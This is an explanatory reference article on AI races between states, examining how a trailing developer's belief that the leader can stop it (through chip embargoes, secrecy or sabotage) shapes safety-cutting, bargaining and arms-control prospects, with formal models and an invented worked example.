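# How AI races change when the trailing side believes it can be stopped

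## Races, denial and the follower's belief

In an AI race, two or more developers, usually states or companies, each try to build very powerful artificial intelligence before the others do. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The side in front is the leader and the side behind is the follower. In most recent writing, the United States is the leader and China is the follower, but the theory applies to any such pair.

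Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition, under which an actor is racing when its main motive in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. They add that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. For AI, that line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They doubt that AGI would confer one, but a state that merely fears a rival might get one already has reason to race. The term "arms race" fits AI less well. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars mostly avoid the term for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a weapon system.

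Racing matters for safety because safety work takes time. Testing a new system for dangerous abilities, studying whether it behaves as its makers intend, and holding it back if the results are bad all take weeks or months. A developer that expects to lose by weeks or months has a reason to shorten or skip this work, which is called safety cutting. The incentive is also lopsided, because a catastrophic accident would hurt both sides but only the winner gets the prize for finishing first.

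Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out, and reject, an argument for racing based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the risks of racing are much larger than its advocates allow, and that a state can influence whether its rival races at all.

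Whoever is right about the payoffs, the matrix has only two moves, racing and not racing. Yet the same authors say that anyone who accepts the case for racing must both avoid slowing down and slow the competitor. If slowing the competitor is added as a move, the follower has to consider whether the leader will stop it before it finishes, as well as how large the gap is.

### What a leader can withhold

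Denial is any action by the leader that stops, caps or slows the follower's programme. The leader can withhold inputs, protect knowledge, or resort to sabotage and open attack.

The main inputs to a frontier model (one at the limit of current ability) are data, skilled people, electricity and compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that run them. Compute is the easiest of these to withhold. Chips have to be made, shipped and installed, and each can go to only one buyer, whereas a training method can be copied and emailed anywhere. The scale of frontier training also helps the leader. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a large project hard to hide. Hatz found that several governance proposals treat the chip supply chain as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium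 needed to build a nuclear bomb. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

The comparison with uranium has limits, because chips already delivered keep working and a follower can learn to make its own. Barnett and Scher list how long that would take as a question that still needs research. They also caution that today's dependence on huge, visible clusters of chips could change.

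Knowledge is harder to contain. The leader can guard its model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model) and its algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get more out of the same chips. A rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Hatz recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes that even with security that strong, key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The physicist Leó Szilárd's earlier effort to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret had, at best, limited success.

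Sabotage and attack have a longer record. In *Beyond deterrence*, Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) use the term "capability elimination" for destroying an adversary's means before the adversary can use them. Their examples include the Allied commando raids on heavy-water plants that served the Nazi nuclear programme, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that Israel and the United States designed to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities. The AI versions range from corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. The most extreme is preventive war, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count among the catastrophic risks of a race because states that believe AGI brings domination have a motive to fight before a rival gets it.

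Denial also varies in strength, which much loose talk about "stopping China" obscures. Stopping the follower means that it never reaches the goal, capping means that its programme continues but stays below some level, and slowing means that it reaches the goal later. The military phrase "deny, degrade, or delay", which Gallagher (2019) applies to aggression in *State of (Deterrence by) Denial*, is a rough parallel. The strength of an act can depend on how often the leader repeats it. A single raid slows a programme, but repeating it every few years may cap the programme. Zilincik and Sweijs describe something close to this in Israel's practice of periodically destroying whatever weapons Hamas has rebuilt, without expecting to end the conflict.

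The value of slowing is the hardest to estimate. A one-year delay decides the race if the leader is eight months from finishing, but may not affect the outcome if the finish is ten years away. The value also depends on how the delay compares with the follower's catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

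Besides affecting a programme directly, denial can also influence the thinking of whoever runs it. The standard vocabulary for this second effect comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set it out in a Princeton monograph in January 1959. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) developed that vocabulary and sought to join deterrence and defense in one framework.

Snyder was writing about Soviet armies and Western Europe. For him, deterrence by denial means having forces that can "block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains" (quoted in Zilincik and Sweijs). Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, in Snyder's case with nuclear weapons. In the more general definitions in the Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lecture notes, which don't mention territory, denial convinces an adversary that the attack will not succeed at an acceptable cost,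 and punishment threatens unacceptable harm afterwards.

A ticket barrier at a metro station is deterrence by denial. Most people without a ticket do not try to get through because they expect to fail. Some cities have no barriers and instead send inspectors through the trains to issue large fines, which is deterrence by punishment. A passenger without a ticket will very likely reach the right stop, but the possible fine puts people off trying.

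Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, puts the difference in terms a modeller can use. Denial raises the probability that the defender defeats the attempt, while punishment raises the aggressor's costs. A formula from the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, reproduces, shows how the two trade off. Deterrence should hold when the aggressor believes that

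p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here B is what the aggressor gains from success, C is the cost of the attempt, R is the damage it expects to suffer, and p is the probability that the defender responds (or, for denial, that the block works). Suppose success is worth 100. If the aggressor would lose only 20 in total by failing, it is deterred only if it thinks the block is at least 83% likely to work. If it would lose 900, a 10% chance is enough. Yamashita's comparison of punishment and denial, which draws on the 1959 monograph, follows this pattern. Punishment is severe but doubtful, since a defender that uses nuclear weapons invites nuclear retaliation, while denial is milder and much more likely to happen.

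A race changes this calculation because a follower that does nothing may see the leader win, whereas George's aggressor can do nothing and keep what it has. If the follower counts the leader's win as a loss of 100, avoiding that loss adds to the prize and raises B to 200, so the follower must now think a block is about 91% certain before it is deterred. A level of denial that would deter an ordinary aggressor can therefore fail against a follower that fears losing enough. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, per Concordiam's review of a book on deterrence, similarly cautions that although defences need only be good enough to convince, a highly motivated challenger may go ahead even when it will probably fail.

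Yamashita notes that Snyder conceded there is no absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. A strike on a data centre would do both, by ending a training run and destroying a great deal of expensive property. Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defence matters more for AI races. Deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability. A chip embargo can do either. It reduces the follower's capability regardless of what the follower believes, but it changes what the follower attempts only through those beliefs.

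### Actual and perceived deniability

Arguments about denial often run together four matters that can come apart.

Whether denial would actually work depends on how many chips the follower has stored or can smuggle in, how soon it can make good ones, how much it can achieve with fewer chips, and how well the leader knows where the follower's data centres are. Neither government can be sure of all of this, even about itself.

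Perceived deniability is the follower's own estimate of the chance that denial would succeed against it. The follower acts on this estimate whether or not it is accurate. Gallagher, then a member of the US Congress, similarly argues that the credibility of any deterrent depends on what the target believes. Soviet leaders may have thought that the United States could not keep them out of Western Europe but could and would destroy much of Russia if they invaded. If so, the threat of punishment deterred them, rather than the prospect of denial.

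A follower that wrongly thinks it can be stopped may abandon a programme that would have succeeded, or take desperate steps against a danger that does not exist. One that wrongly thinks it cannot be stopped will keep racing, perhaps cutting safety, until the leader stops it. Wirtz (2018) observes that one or even both sides in a war have often misjudged its likely outcome, with ruinous results. Such errors are also hard to correct. Jervis's classic *Deterrence and Perception* cites the finding from cognitive psychology that people's images of others change slowly and survive contrary information. A follower's view of its own exposure may therefore lag years behind the facts, though Jervis admits that scholars know remarkably little about how states judge credibility.

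The leader and the follower may disagree about whether denial would work. A leader that is sure it can stop the follower can spend time on safety, but it may lose its lead if it is wrong. Leaders also misread what the follower believes. Jervis found that statesmen tend to assume that others see the world as they do. For example, in 1907–08 President Theodore Roosevelt played up a dispute with Japan so that Britain would restrain the Japanese, but the British decided that Washington needed the warning instead.

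A leader can try to close such gaps by showing what it can do. Zilincik and Sweijs argue that this is easier for denial than for punishment, because exercises and demonstrations can show a capability, but nothing can fully show a willingness to retaliate. Their argument holds for armies and probably for export controls, but much less for cyber-sabotage, where a demonstration also shows the target which vulnerability to fix.

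Two governments can agree that denial would work but disagree about when. An embargo on new chips may barely affect this year's training runs but cripple those three years later. A follower that expects this faces a closing window, a period in which it can still act but expects to be less able to act later. The follower may also doubt that denial would last. According to Jervis, Hitler believed Britain and France's threat to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen. A follower might likewise expect the leader to impose sanctions but then tire of them.

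### The question and five answers

How a follower reacts to believing that the leader can stop it affects how much each side cuts back on safety, whether they cooperate, and which arms-control agreements they will sign and keep. This reaction is hard to predict by intuition. Zilincik and Sweijs argue that denial has its effects largely through emotion, and the emotions they list include both resignation, which would lead a follower to give up, and fear, which may lead it to do almost anything. Their article is conceptual and does not try to measure which reaction is more common.

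Five answers compete:

- A follower that expects to be stopped has little to gain by hurrying, so it settles for what it can get, and the leader can spend its secure lead on safety.
- A follower that fears denial hurries while it still can, and is more likely to cut corners, hide its work or strike first.
- Denial does most good as a threat held in reserve, because a follower that the leader has already cut off has nothing left to lose by defying it.
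- Serious agreement needs a follower that the leader cannot stop, since a leader with the power to stop its rival has little reason to bargain.
- Each side can wreck the other's programme, leader and follower alike, and this shared exposure (its proponents call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is what could hold both of them back.

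## From the size of the lead to the follower's belief: the models and a worked example

All five answers depend on what the follower expects denial to do, but the best-known models of AI races omit that expectation. In these models, the size of the lead largely determines how much each side cuts back on safety, and the follower keeps building whatever happens.

### How a lead buys safety

Many later modellers have built on the race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

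A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking gives the follower at most about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. These are equal when

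s = Δ/e

and that is the level the leader chooses. If the leader took more care than this, the follower would gain by cutting corners and overtaking. If it took less, it would be running a risk for nothing. With enmity at 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The follower would have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, and 0.2 is also what it expects from letting the leader win. If the lead doubles to 0.6, the leader can afford complete safety.

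Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability (even its own), 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When enmity is low, though, the race can be safer if each team knows both capabilities than if it knows only its own.

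Safety here can be increased by a bigger lead or by less enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same formula to developers who promise part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that every developer values as much as its own profits, enmity halves, and so does the lead needed for full safety.

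Denial could enter this model only as a larger Δ, which the follower would not have anticipated. An embargo that cut the follower's capability by 0.1 would raise the leader's safety by 0.1/e (up to the maximum of 1), so more denial would never make the winner less safe.

### When the lead only shifts the odds

In that race the higher score wins for certain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace certainty with odds. If the two states follow the same policy, the front-runner wins with probability

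P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is again the lead and σ is uncertainty about the technology. With no lead, P is a half. As the lead grows P approaches 1, and it gets there faster when σ is small. Each state either races, which means a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. (In the formal model a pausing state can still win.) Racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.15 of lead. Disaster can cost a state more than a safe win is worth, and the main result is that once this cost is high enough, pausing is in each state's own interest.

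Suppose the prize is winner-takes-all, σ = 0.1 and neither state leads. Both states race if the loss from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If the loss is more than about 8.9 times that value, both pause (Safe Harmony). In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust).

With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because its chance of winning is about 95% if both pause and still 82% if only the follower races. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from about 5% to 18%, so the follower races unless it puts the cost of disaster at 3.9 or more. Roussel and colleagues call this situation, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, Subversion. The leader's obvious response would be to stop the follower, but the model doesn't include that option.

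Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on perceptions, and they devote a section to evidence that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising. Their suggested extensions include differing beliefs about that cost and uncertainty about the size of the gap, but not a belief about being stopped.

### When capabilities are uncertain

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model by adding a parameter, m, called decisiveness. When m is near zero, the race is close to a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better-placed state wins for certain, as in the 2013 model. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because states are tempted to cut corners only if doing so is likely to change who wins.

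They then compare secrecy with openness. If each state knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut corners because they suspect they are behind. If both capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, while close rivals cut safety drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on m. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy until decisiveness reached about 6, and riskier beyond that.

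In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". They interpret this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to bother competing. The US Air Force did believe it was far behind, and privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building faster. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. The United States had raced hard while wrongly believing it was the follower, and there is no sign in this account that it feared being stopped.

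Two of their other cases fit the model less well. They argue that most states don't pursue nuclear weapons because everyone can see how far behind they are, but add that a race would risk strong international retaliation. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, also faced isolation or retaliation if others discovered its programme. Both explanations include fear of what other states will do to a programme, which is not in the equations. The gap between the two sides can't represent that fear, because how far behind a state is doesn't determine how easily others can stop it.

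### A follower that can always build

Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. both assume that the follower may lose the race but that nobody can stop it from building. This assumption is common. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe.

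In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explicitly assume that exactly one country will build AGI and that each country can always choose to accelerate. In their basic game, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, if the gain in its chance of being first, multiplied by the advantage of being first, exceeds the shared loss from a riskier AGI. They also assume that both countries perceive the benefits and risks in the same way, and leave differing perceptions to later work.

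Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to addressing the gap. They note that their model assumes that states enter the race, and that if states could choose how much to spend, staying out might be best. A follower that thinks denial is likely must decide whether to stay out.

### A worked example

The following example is original to this reference. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates for the United States or China. The lead stays the same throughout, so any change in the follower's behaviour comes from its belief about denial.

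Winning is worth 0 to the follower, losing −0.6 and disaster −1. (This is Armstrong and colleagues' scale moved down by one, with enmity at 0.6.) The follower has three options:

- It can concede, in which case the leader wins safely and the follower gets −0.6.
- It can build carefully. This takes two periods and wins with chance 0.5. Otherwise the leader wins.
- It can rush. This takes one period, wins with chance 0.4 and causes a disaster with chance 0.2. Otherwise the leader wins.

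Either way, building takes 0.06 off the follower's payoff at the start. The follower believes that denial has a chance h of succeeding in each period it spends building. If denial succeeds, the follower loses and gets −0.6.

Since conceding is always available, the useful quantity is how much better than conceding each kind of building is. A careful programme survives both periods with chance (1 − h)². It then has a 0.5 chance of turning a loss into a win, which is worth 0.6. The gain is

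0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − h)² − 0.06 = 0.3(1 − h)² − 0.06

A rushed programme has to survive only one period. If it does, it has a 0.4 chance of gaining 0.6 and a 0.2 chance of a disaster, which is 0.4 worse than losing. The gain is

(0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4)(1 − h) − 0.06 = 0.16(1 − h) − 0.06

A follower that feels completely safe from denial expects a gain of 0.24 from careful work and 0.10 from rushing, so it works carefully. As h rises, both gains shrink, but the gain from careful work shrinks faster because careful work has to get through two periods. The two gains are equal when 1 − h = 0.16/0.3, or h ≈ 0.47. Above that, the follower rushes. Rushing no longer yields a net gain once 1 − h falls to 0.06/0.16, or h = 0.625, and the follower then concedes.

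The follower is careful when h is below 0.47, rushes from there to 0.625, and concedes above that. The chance of disaster is zero while the follower is careful, jumps to about 11% when it starts to rush, falls to 7.5% as h approaches 0.625, and returns to zero when it concedes. These percentages assume that the follower's belief is correct. If it believes h is 0.5 but the leader never acts, the follower rushes and the chance of disaster is the full 20%. Underestimating h mostly wastes money. A follower that thinks h is 0.3 when it is really 0.7 builds carefully, and the leader stops it 91% of the time.

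The rushing band exists because a longer programme gives the leader more opportunities to stop it. Suppose instead that denial came once and had the same chance h of stopping a careful or a rushed programme. The gain would be 0.3(1 − h) − 0.06 from careful work and 0.16(1 − h) − 0.06 from rushing, so careful work would be better at every h below 1. The follower would be careful up to h = 0.8 and concede beyond that. Denial that is equally likely to stop either programme can discourage the follower from building, but it can't change which programme the follower prefers.

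*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a related idea. Safe development takes more rounds than unsafe development, but in each round an unsafe developer may be found out and lose that round's payoff. This risk discourages unsafe development, as an inspector who looks for missing precautions would. A chip embargo or a saboteur, however, does not normally spare a programme because it is careful.

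### Which results depend on the numbers

If exposure builds up over time and careful work takes longer, a rising h always hurts careful work more in proportion. That much does not depend on the numbers chosen. Whether the follower ever rushes does:

- If building cost more than about 0.085, the follower would go straight from careful work to conceding. If building were free, it would never concede, however likely denial seemed.
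- If rushing caused disaster with a chance above about 0.26 (with the chance of winning still 0.4), the follower would never rush.
- If enmity were below about 0.55, the rushing band would also vanish. At 0.8 it would stretch from h = 0.30 to about 0.79.

A follower that hates losing therefore starts to rush at a lower risk of denial and takes longer to give up. The thresholds of 0.47 and 0.625 apply only to this example.

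The model also assumes that h is constant, which is probably generous. Suppose instead that the follower faces a closing window, with no risk of denial in the first period and a 0.5 chance in the second. Careful work then gains 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.09 and rushing gains 0.10, so the follower rushes. No threat confined to the second period could make it concede, because it can finish before the threat matters. Since nothing stops the rushed programme, the chance of disaster is 20%, higher than at any point in the constant-h version when the follower's belief is correct.

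The example also simplifies by assuming that the leader does not choose its own level of safety, that the leader loses nothing by denial, and that the follower cannot hide.

### The price of a deal

Now suppose the leader can offer the follower money, chips or a share of the benefits in return for not building. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the leader gives the follower technical discoveries in other areas. Assume for the moment that both sides would keep the deal, that they agree about h, and that the leader has the same payoffs as the follower (0, −0.6 and −1).

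The follower would agree not to build for no less than it would gain by building. The leader would offer at most what it expects to lose if the follower builds. Against a careful follower, the leader has a 0.5(1 − h)² chance of losing 0.6, an expected loss of 0.3(1 − h)². Against a rushing follower, it has a 0.4(1 − h) chance of losing 0.6 and a 0.2(1 − h) chance of losing 1, an expected loss of 0.44(1 − h). The difference between the most the leader would offer and the least the follower would accept is the joint gain, which the two can divide between them.

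| h | Follower's choice without a deal | Chance of disaster | Follower's price | Most the leader would pay | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | careful | 0 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | careful | 0 | 0.087 | 0.147 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | careful | 0 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | rush | 10% | 0.020 | 0.220 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | rush | 8% | 0.004 | 0.176 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | concede | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

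As h rises, the follower can demand steadily less for a deal, as the usual intuition about bargaining from weakness suggests. But the joint gain from a deal is largest when the follower can demand almost nothing, because the follower is then rushing. While the follower is careful, a deal saves only the 0.06 it would have spent on building, since anything else one side gains the other loses. Once the follower rushes, a deal also avoids a possible disaster, which is bad for both sides, and the joint gain jumps to about 0.20.

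The leader's column shows that more denial can leave the leader worse off. Without a deal, a leader facing h = 0.3 expects to lose 0.147, while one facing h = 0.6 expects to lose 0.176. Raising h from 0.4 to 0.5 roughly doubles the leader's expected loss, from 0.108 to 0.22. The leader gets the full benefit of denial only if it raises h above 0.625, and a leader that cannot do that might prefer to be less threatening.

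In the careful band, if careful work carries no risk of disaster and both sides mind losing equally, the joint gain equals the building cost regardless of the other numbers. The size of the jump depends on the disaster figures. If rushing were only a little riskier than careful work, preventing it would gain little.

### When the two sides disagree

So far both sides have used the same h. Suppose instead that the follower puts the chance of denial at 0.3 per period and the leader puts it at 0.7. The follower will not give up its programme for less than 0.087. If the leader assumes the follower shares its estimate of 0.7, it expects the follower to concede without being offered anything. The leader therefore offers nothing, and the follower builds.

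Telling the leader what the follower believes would not be enough to fix this. A leader that knows the follower will build, but still trusts its own estimate of 0.7, thinks a careful programme has only a 9% chance of surviving both periods. It puts its expected loss at 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 and will not give up 0.087 to avoid that. When the follower's estimate is 0.3, a deal is possible only if the leader's estimate is below about 0.46.

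When the follower would rush, the leader has to fear a disaster as well as a defeat. If the follower thinks h is 0.5, it asks for only 0.02. A leader that thinks h is 0.7 and knows the follower will rush expects to lose 0.13, so there is plenty of room for a deal. But if the leader wrongly expects the follower to concede, it again offers nothing, and the follower rushes when an offer of 0.02 could have stopped it. In this example, misjudging what the follower believes can do more damage than disagreeing with it.

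An old explanation of war involves the same kind of disagreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because wars are costly, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

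It matters that the two estimates of victory add up to more than one. In the denial example, the leader gives itself a 0.7 chance of stopping the programme in any one period and the follower gives itself a 0.7 chance of getting through, so they can't both be right.

Fearon thinks optimism alone doesn't explain war. Rational leaders who learn that a rival disagrees about the likely outcome should suspect that the rival knows something they don't, and both could gain by pooling what they know. He argues that they don't do so because each side has reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or conceal it because revealing it would help the enemy. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. In 1904 Russian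 leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they were almost certain they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence about both armies, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty.

Both motives apply to denial. A follower that privately thinks h is 0.5 can ask for only 0.02, but if it convinces the leader that it thinks h is 0.1, it can ask for 0.18. It will therefore insist that nobody can stop it whether or not it believes this, so the leader has reason to discount the claim. Proof would be more persuasive, but to show that an embargo will fail, the follower might have to reveal its stockpiles and smuggling routes, and the leader could then close those routes.

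## The view that denial makes followers settle and gives leaders time for safety

In the worked example, a follower concedes if it puts the chance of denial above 0.625 per period, and its rival then has no reason to hurry. Several influential people in American AI want roughly this outcome. They argue that without advanced chips China would fall too far behind to compete, and that American developers could then be more cautious.

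Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wanted the United States to build a lead of about two years, so that it could spend several months on safety work and still be ahead, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He argued that Chinese leaders would accept because they would know they could not win. He also recognized that a losing side might try sabotage, and gave that as a reason to offer the deal.

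Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would scale up quickly, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it. Eventually even the adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies". In January 2025 Amodei argued that chips would be the deciding factor. According to a passage in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), if China can't get millions of them, "we'll (at least temporarily) live in a unipolar world".

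Amodei draws the clearest link to safety in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully while still finishing first. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), estimates that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the same essay urged the US government to sell China neither advanced AI chips nor the machines for making them.

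In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argues that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety but keep its export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and agrees with the reasoning that America has other ways to slow or restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

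Denial works this way only if the follower gives up and the leader uses the extra time to improve safety, and each condition needs its own evidence.

### Why a small lead can end a race

In the 1980s, economists studied when a firm racing for a patent would give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) and *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) give conditions under which a follower drops out even when it is only slightly behind. Each firm has to be able to see the other's progress and respond to it.

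A small example with invented numbers shows why. The prize is worth 12. The leader is two steps from the finish and the follower is three. They take turns, and on each turn a side can stand still, walk one step for 3, or sprint two steps for 8. It is the follower's turn.

1. Suppose the follower walks one step, so that both are two steps away. The leader can now sprint, pay 8 and win 12. If it walked instead, the follower would sprint past it and win. So the leader sprints, and the follower has lost 3.
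2. Suppose the follower sprints. It is now one step from the finish, but the leader again sprints and wins. The follower has lost 8.
3. The follower therefore does best to stop at once, although with no rival it could have walked to the finish and made a profit of 3.
4. With the follower gone, the leader walks its last two steps for 6 instead of sprinting for 8.

If the follower expects that the leader would cut corners to stay ahead, the leader never has to do it and can develop AI carefully. This is the outcome Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope for.

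A leader that rules out sprinting, perhaps because a safety law forbids it, removes the threat that kept the follower out. The follower walks one step and draws level. If the leader then walked too, the follower would sprint to the finish, so the leader gives up, and the follower walks the rest of the way and earns its profit of 3.

Denial can solve this problem. If an embargo raised the follower's price for a single step from 3 to anything above 4, finishing would cost the follower at least as much as the prize is worth, and it would stay out whatever the leader had promised. This is probably the best economic argument for combining a slowdown at home with export controls, as Amodei does.

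### When the follower can leap

Fudenberg and colleagues also showed two cases in which the result fails. If the leader sees its rival's progress only after a delay, the follower can speed up in secret and get ahead before the leader responds. If research goes in stages and luck matters, the follower may reach the next stage first.

In the example, suppose the follower can leap, paying 3 on its turn for a 40% chance of finishing outright. That chance is worth 4.8, so the follower keeps racing. The leader's best move also changes from walking to sprinting, which gives it a certain profit of 4. If it walks, it pays 3, has a 40% chance of losing on the follower's turn, and otherwise pays another 3 and wins, for an expected profit of 2.4.

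If denial cut the odds of a leap to 20%, the gamble would be worth only 2.4, so the follower would quit and the leader could slow down again. In this example, removing the chance of a leap matters more than pushing the follower further back. But if avoiding defeat is worth another 8 to the follower, a 20% chance is worth 4, and the follower gambles anyway.

Much of what a follower in AI gains from the leader only helps it catch up. Stealing a model, or training one on the outputs of a rival's (distillation), can bring a follower close to level but gives it nothing the leader lacks. To leap ahead, it needs its own discoveries and the chips to exploit them. Chip controls should therefore make a leap less likely, unless the discovery is a method that needs far fewer chips. Secrecy may be the larger worry, because AI systems that speed up research could let a hidden project advance a long way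 before outsiders notice.

A real follower may also settle without dropping out. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting second place in models and winning on applications such as robots and drones. Under this strategy, China uses smuggled chips and stolen advances to hold the gap in models at one or two years instead of four or five. That keeps it close enough to benefit if the leader stumbles. The strategy also depends on China's leaders not believing in superintelligence, because a gap of one or two years would look much worse to them if they did.

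A government told it is about to lose may also not calculate as the patent models assume. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A newspaper editorial is weak evidence of what a government will do, but nothing in this one suggests that China is preparing to accept terms. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

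### How long the leader can wait

If the follower does not give up, the leader's time for safety is limited by how quickly the follower can catch up. The economist Li Gan has modelled this. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures each side's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is whatever it learns from the leader. In the simplest version, its speed is

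a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower has a lot to learn from the leader when the gap is wide, and less as it narrows.

Now suppose the leader halts with a gap of G₀. At first the follower closes the gap at speed a + δG₀, but diffusion fades as it gets closer, and by the end only its own research is left. It draws level after

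T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a

The quantity u compares diffusion with the follower's own research when the leader halts. A larger u means that the follower has been relying more on the leader and slows down more once the leader stops. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites much the same effect as a reason for the United States to slow down even without an agreement, because the American models that Chinese developers draw on would be less capable.

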